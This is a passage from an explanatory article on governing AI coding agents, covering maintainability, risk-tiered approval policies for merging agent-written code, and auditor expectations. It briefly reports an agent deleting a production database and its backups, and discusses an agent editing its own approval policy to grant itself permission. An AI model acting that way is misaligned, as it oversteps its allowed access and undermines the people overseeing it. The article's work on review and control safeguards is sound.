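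He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality at the company they studied, but their measures couldn't detect a slow decline. So nobody in this debate has yet measured whether quality declines slowly, as Horthy fears.

He also cites outages. The *Financial Times* reported that an Amazon service went down in December after an incident involving Kiro, the company's AI coding tool. Amazon blamed "user error, not AI error". Either way, one bad change can take down a well-designed system, so an outage is weak evidence that the code had been getting worse.

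### Could something other than reading keep the code in order?

Joe Ruscio, who interviewed Horthy for Heavybit, asked whether a factory could devote every fifth task to cleaning up the code. Horthy replied that when he gives a model only a general instruction to improve some code, he almost always throws away the result. He had given Fable fairly specific guidance for reorganising 5,000 lines of his company's ugliest interface code, and it still introduced patterns he disliked. He gets better results when he names the faults he wants removed.

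That is more encouraging for automation than he suggests. If models can fix a fault once someone names it, a team can list its common faults and have agents check every change for them. The Tech Trenches engineer turns each correction into a written rule that the agent reads at the start of a session. One rule, to check the design file before building any part of a page, reportedly cut repeated interface fixes by about 80%. But someone has to notice a fault before writing a rule for it, and people notice few faults in code they don't read.

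PostHog has a different explanation for bad design. PostHog says most software factories give the agent a ticket but no information about how customers use the product or what they complain about. An engineer who knew those things would make better guesses about what the code will have to do next. PostHog sells software that collects this information, so it benefits from this explanation, but it is probably right that context helps. At PostHog, 63% of changed lines are in existing files and the most common type of change is a fix, so knowing what goes wrong for users ought to help with much of the work.

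However, context doesn't resolve the point about training. An agent may know that the shop plans to sell in euros next year and still write the pound sign into 30 files if it hasn't been trained to consider the work this will cause. PostHog is also more cautious in practice than in its argument. Agents write about 70% of its pull requests, and people at least skim 80% or more of those.

A talk on AI Engineer's site proposes moving people's attention from the code to the running system, with better monitoring, trial runs alongside the live version, and the ability to reverse a change quickly. These measures would catch many faults that neither a plan nor a reading of the code reveals, such as the one that sent parcels to an old address. They do little for maintainability, because a team that can reverse yesterday's change in minutes still can't reverse six months of changes that later work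 depends on.

Ayende's more old-fashioned answer, in *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, is to limit how much damage any change can do. He recommends clear boundaries between the parts of a program, small changes, and adding new code rather than editing old code where possible. If the shop's delivery charges are in one module that the rest of the program uses in only two or three ways, an agent can write bad code inside it and a team can later replace the whole module. This leaves less code that someone has to read closely, because the boundaries matter more than what is inside them. Some close reading is still needed, and Ayende doesn't trust a second agent to do it. He calls having one agent write the code and another review it "a short trip to madness".

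## Which changes can merge without a person?

A team that limits how much damage a change can do may be willing to merge some changes that nobody has read. To choose them, it needs an approval policy, which is a set of written rules for which changes an agent may approve and which need a person. *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* (Spargo, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched a product on 23 November 2026 that applies such a policy automatically. Anthropic has also described how it decides which of its own changes need a person.

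### How Claude Ship approves a change

Claude Ship consists of three agents that work on pull requests on GitHub:

- Code Review looks for faults. It compares the change with the rest of the codebase, checks its own findings and posts them on the pull request.
- PR Steward fixes faults. It deals with failed tests, conflicts with other changes, and reviewers' comments. After each edit it posts a note on what it changed and how to undo it. It can't approve or merge anything.
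- Claude Approvals decides whether the change needs a person. It follows the approval policy, which the team writes in plain language and keeps in a file with the code.

The policy can use Code Review's findings or the team's own classifiers, which are written descriptions of the kinds of change Claude should recognise. Suppose the online shop's policy lets Claude approve corrections to help pages but requires a person for anything that affects payments. An agent changes "recieve" to "receive" on the returns page. Code Review finds nothing wrong, and Claude Approvals recognises a help-page correction and approves it. If the shop has also turned on GitHub's auto-merge, which merges a pull request once it meets the project's requirements, the correction is merged without anyone reading it. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's documentation describes this route.

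An agent that could edit the policy could give itself permission for anything. Addy Osmani, now writing for Anthropic, describes one safeguard in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (2026). `/ship`, the command that lets developers try the process on their own work, refuses to commit files that set rules for agents or the project, so the developer has to commit them by hand. That doesn't ensure that a second person reads the new rules, and agents are poor at reviewing their own instructions, so a team should require human approval for any change to the policy file.

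Anthropic warns that Claude Ship "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues". According to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, the company advises most customers to start Claude Approvals in observe-only mode, where the agent reports what it would have approved but people still decide.

The trial has to be long to show much. Suppose Claude would have approved 200 of the shop's changes, and people reviewed all 200 and found no serious fault. The true rate of serious faults could still be as high as 1.5%, because at that rate 200 clean changes in a row would happen about one time in 20. If the shop then let Claude approve 1,000 changes a month, up to 15 of them could contain a serious fault. The rate could be even higher if the reviewers missed faults, and they may not look very hard when they know an agent has already passed a change.

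Anthropic's example of an automatic approval is a documentation fix. A customer was confused by a page that implied a certain key could retrieve usage data for some subscription plans. A product manager asked Claude whether anyone was working on a correction, and Claude opened a pull request with one. Code Review found no blocking issues, Claude Approvals passed the change, and it merged that evening. But Help Net Security also reports that "a documentation reviewer signed off", and doesn't make clear whether the reviewer was a person. If so, this was a quick approval of a change that somebody had read.

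### Anthropic's own tiers

Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that Claude produces about 90% of the code the team has to check. They also report that the number of changes merged each day into Anthropic's main codebase, which is separate from Claude Code's, rose from about 2,500 in May to over 30,000 in September. If a person spent half an hour reviewing each of those 30,000 changes, Anthropic would need almost 1,900 full-time reviewers.

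In the Claude Code team's process, a classifier reads each change and assigns it to one of three tiers, which @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」* lists in full:

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, features that only Anthropic's staff use, additions that are switched off for users | None, if the automated reviews and security checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and the instructions given to the model | One |
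| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can flag a change for another person to review even when the tier doesn't require one, and changes to some parts of the code always need a person. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human in the loop, who can be the author. For Claude Ship's customers, Spargo reports that a policy can specify whether the author counts towards the required approvals. If the author counts, a change can have one human approval without an independent reader.

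The low tier relies heavily on protections that come after approval. New features usually go to Anthropic's staff first, behind a flag (a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release), and then to the public in stages. The author and an engineer on weekly duty watch for problems, and the team can turn off the flag or reverse the change if something goes wrong. Code behind a flag can't do much harm to customers until somebody turns the flag on. A team that copied the tier without controlling the flags would let unread code reach its users.

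From June to September, merged pull requests to Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is limited evidence that agents can take over most of the reading without any loss of quality, because the figures cover all merged pull requests together, including those that one or two people approved, and don't show how often the unread ones failed. The figures are also Anthropic's own and unaudited, and Anthropic published them around the time it began selling the method.

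The share of reverted changes can also fall without any kind of change becoming safer. Suppose a team reverts 1% of its low-risk changes and 5% of the rest:

| Month | Low-risk changes | Other changes | Reverts | Share reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 100 | 900 | 1 + 45 = 46 | 4.6% |
| September | 1,300 | 900 | 13 + 45 = 58 | 2.6% |

In this example, merged changes more than double and the reverted share falls by 43% only because the team makes many more easy changes. The number of reverts goes up. Anthropic may have really improved, since it worked on its review agents during this period, but we can't tell from its two figures whether it did or whether the mix of easy and hard changes shifted.

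Reverts are also an incomplete record of failures, as they were at the company that He and colleagues studied. The Claude Code team can turn off a broken feature with its flag instead of reverting the change. The team also monitors incidents, and treats a rise in either incidents or reverts as a sign that it has cut human review too far. But it has no circuit breaker to automatically tighten approval when those rates rise, and the engineers want one before they let more changes merge without a person. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) also points out a missing control.

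Another weakness is that every reviewing agent in the process is Claude. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) examines 51 cases in which a different model reviewed a change that Claude had passed. In 29 of them (57%), the second model found a serious bug. This is one developer's record, and paddo may have asked for a second opinion mostly on difficult changes. A second review by Claude might also have found some of the bugs. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of making Claude's approval the last check on anything important.

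### What should decide the tier

The simplest policies use one factor. In *AI Code Review*, Phoenix uses blast radius, which is how far the damage spreads if the change is wrong. But a fault found after a year does more harm than one found within a minute, even if both do equal damage each day. The software engineer Birgitta Böckeler considers the probability of a mistake, its impact, and how easily someone would detect it. *Files you must review AI generated code*, an online guide, adds whether the team can reverse the damage.

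These factors fit together in a rough formula. If a change merges unread, the expected harm is

p × (r × t + u).

Here p is the chance that a serious fault has got past the automated checks, r is the harm the fault does each hour, t is the number of hours until the team notices it and reverses the change, and u is any harm that reversing the change won't repair.

The formula gives very different results for four changes the shop might make. The numbers are invented, but the order should be realistic.

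| Change | p | r | t | u | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake on the returns page | 0.1% | £1 | 48 hours | £0 | 5p |
| Update the outside code that resizes product photos | 2% | £50 | 10 hours | £1,000 | £30 |
| Refund the delivery charge when a customer returns a whole order | 3% | £20 | 720 hours | £0 | £432 |
| Move addresses to a new database table and delete the old one | 2% | £200 | 5 hours | £100,000 | £2,020 |

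Suppose a half-hour review costs £30 and the reviewer would catch 60% of serious faults. Reviewing the spelling correction would save only 3p on average, far less than the review costs, so the correction can merge without a person.

A person needs to review the refund rule. If the agent accidentally writes it to refund delivery on partial returns too, no page crashes and no customer complains. The shop would probably notice when it did its monthly accounts, so t is 720 hours. Review would save about £259 on average.

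The last change is a database migration, which changes how the stored data is structured. Most faulty code stops doing harm once the team restores the old version, but restoring the old code won't bring back addresses that a migration deleted. Two people should approve this change, and the shop should make a backup and test that it works. A good backup might protect the data better than a second reviewer, since it would greatly reduce the risk of permanent data loss.

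The photo update is harder to classify. Programs depend on a lot of outside code, and the pull request for an update may change only a version number. A person who reads that line learns almost nothing about the new code. If they would catch only 5% of serious faults, their review saves £1.50. The shop would do better to run the new version on copies of its photos and wait a few days in case other users report problems. If the outside code handled passwords instead, u would be much larger, and someone should inspect the updated code itself. The policy should also depend on whether a reviewer could spot the fault, because requiring a signature from someone who can't adds delay but little safety.

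O'Reilly makes a similar division without a formula. It recommends reading every line of code that moves money, controls permissions, or destroys data, and reviewing only the design of non-critical tools and changes that good tests already protect. The right boundary also depends on the team. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) contrasts a solo developer who has no users with a team maintaining a ten-year-old application. For the solo developer, r and u may be close to zero for almost any change.

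Estimates of p should account for what agents tend to miss. Their recall is lower on large changes, on bug fixes, and on bugs that the changed lines don't reveal. The length of a change therefore helps estimate p but not u, since a one-line command can delete a table.

### When the classification is wrong

Suppose someone misspelt a column in the shop's database as `adress` years ago. An agent adds the missing "d" and opens a pull request called "Fix typo". The change is a database migration, but a classifier that goes by title and size would put it in the low tier along with the returns page. Once it merges, the hourly job that sends orders to the warehouse fails because it still queries `adress`, and the warehouse stops receiving orders.

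A few mistakes like this are enough to defeat a policy. Suppose the shop merges 1,000 changes a month, of which 600 are as harmless as the spelling correction and 50 are as dangerous as the migration that deletes a table. The classifier sends two of the dangerous changes to the low tier, which nobody reads, and sorts the rest correctly, so it is right 99.8% of the time. The 600 harmless changes have a total expected harm of about £29, while the two misplaced ones have an expected harm of £4,040, over 99% of the risk in that tier. A team testing a classifier should therefore count the dangerous changes it lets through, because overall accuracy doesn't show them.

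Rules based on file locations would catch the `adress` mistake. The guide to risky files recommends reading every line of certain files, even when the change is a single character. If the shop required two people to review any change that alters the database, the title of the pull request wouldn't matter. But file rules miss edits to ordinary files that have important effects, as with the discount code that expired at midnight in London. Anthropic combines classifiers that read the change with a fixed set of paths that always need human review. That catches more mistakes, though both methods could still miss a change that breaks a requirement nobody has written down.

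Another approach is for people to review changes after they merge. *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore* describes a policy that a company worked out with its auditors. Low-risk changes can merge once an AI reviewer has no remaining objections, and high-risk changes need a human reviewer other than the author. Every week, people review every merge the AI approved and use any gaps they find to improve the automation. Checking every merge matters because a small sample would probably miss the two bad changes in 1,000.

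This policy mainly saves waiting time, since someone still reads every change eventually. It also reduces some risks much more than others. If the weekly check caught the faulty refund rule, t would fall from 720 hours to at most 168, and the expected harm from £432 to about £101. The weekly check would not reduce the harm from the deleted addresses, which would already be gone.

### Approving code and permitting actions

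Even a perfect approval policy covers only what agents put in pull requests. In April 2026, an agent deleted a company's production database and its backups with a single API call, a command that one program sends to another. Reviewing code before merging would not have prevented this, because the agent acted directly on the live system.

Restricting what the agent can do helps protect against this. An agent that only needs to edit code shouldn't have a password that lets it delete the live database. If it needs that access, the system can require a person to confirm anything destructive. Backups should be somewhere the agent can't reach, or the same mistake can destroy both the data and the copy.

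Claude Code normally controls such actions through permission settings, which determine when the agent must ask before using a tool. It also has a mode that skips the prompts. Anthropic tells users to run that mode only in isolated environments where the agent can't cause damage, and lets administrators disable it. Developers may be tempted to use it because answering dozens of harmless prompts is tedious, and tedium also leads them to approve pull requests without reading them.

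Anthropic's *Hooks as approval gates* describes a separate gate for releases. A script checks each release command before the agent can run it and refuses any release tool the team hasn't written a rule for. If a command needs a person's answer and nobody is there, Claude Code refuses it. The script relies on records of what people have approved, so the agent must not be able to write to them.

This gate lets an automated process send merged code to staging, a copy of the system for testing, because the approved merge counts as permission. That makes sense if a person approved the merge. If Claude Approvals did, no person has approved either the merge or the move to staging. This may be acceptable on a test copy, but if a team used the same rule for its live system, its decision to let code merge without human review would also let that code be released without human approval, perhaps without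 the team noticing.

Permissions can't replace code review either. The feature that sent parcels to old addresses was supposed to save addresses, so a permission system would have allowed it. The migration needs both controls, with one approval for the code and another before anyone runs it on customers' data.

### Who answers for an unread change?

When a person approves a change, the team at least has someone to ask about it afterwards. Under the Claude Code team's rule, "You land it, you own it," whoever merges a small or medium change is normally expected to fix it if it breaks. When the team reviews an incident, it looks for the check that should have caught the problem instead of blaming that person.

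The rule is harder to apply when software merges the change. In Anthropic's documentation example, a product manager asked whether a fix was underway, and Claude wrote one. If the new page had also been wrong, the product manager might have been surprised to learn that they were responsible for it.

Companies don't seem to agree that the developer is responsible. CloudBees (2026), which sells software delivery tools, surveyed enterprise technology leaders, and 46% said the chief technology officer or the head of engineering is responsible when AI-written code breaks the live system. Only 7% named the developer who shipped the pull request. A senior executive can answer for the policy but is unlikely to know anything about the particular change, so somebody else will still have to work out what happened.

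Auditors may want more than this. Randall writes in *Someone still has to sign it* that they look for one named person on the change and a different one on the approval. He says it doesn't matter whether a model wrote the code, but it is a problem if agents submit changes through a shared account with no accountable person attached. He is describing audit practice on a personal blog, which doesn't establish that any law requires a second person.

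Anthropic's guidance for companies that need this separation of duties is strict. In *AI in the PR review loop*, Anthropic explains that simply requiring a certain number of approvals isn't enough, because GitHub can count a bot's approval as one of them. It recommends the following settings:

- Every part of the codebase has an owner who must approve changes to it, and every owner is a person.
- A new edit cancels earlier approvals, so that nobody can alter a change after its reviewer has read it.
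- Nobody can bypass these rules.
- Agents have no access to the owners' passwords or other credentials.

A company that follows this advice throughout its codebase can't let Claude Approvals merge changes on its own. It can still use Code Review and PR Steward, and use Claude Approvals as an extra check before a person decides.

However, the company that worked out its policy with auditors at Richey May lets low-risk changes merge on an AI review. It makes up for the missing human approval with the weekly human check and keeps its rules in scripts that auditors can inspect. Some auditors evidently don't require a second person to approve every change before it merges. A company that wants the same arrangement should ask its own auditors first, especially if it works in a regulated industry or has promised customers that a person reviews every change.

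When no one reads a change, the clearest person to hold responsible is whoever decided it didn't need review. The shop could name an owner for each rule in its policy file. The owner would approve any change to the rule, check what the rule lets through, and suspend it if faults start to appear. After the "Fix typo" incident, the owner of the rule on spelling corrections would have to explain why it covered the database.
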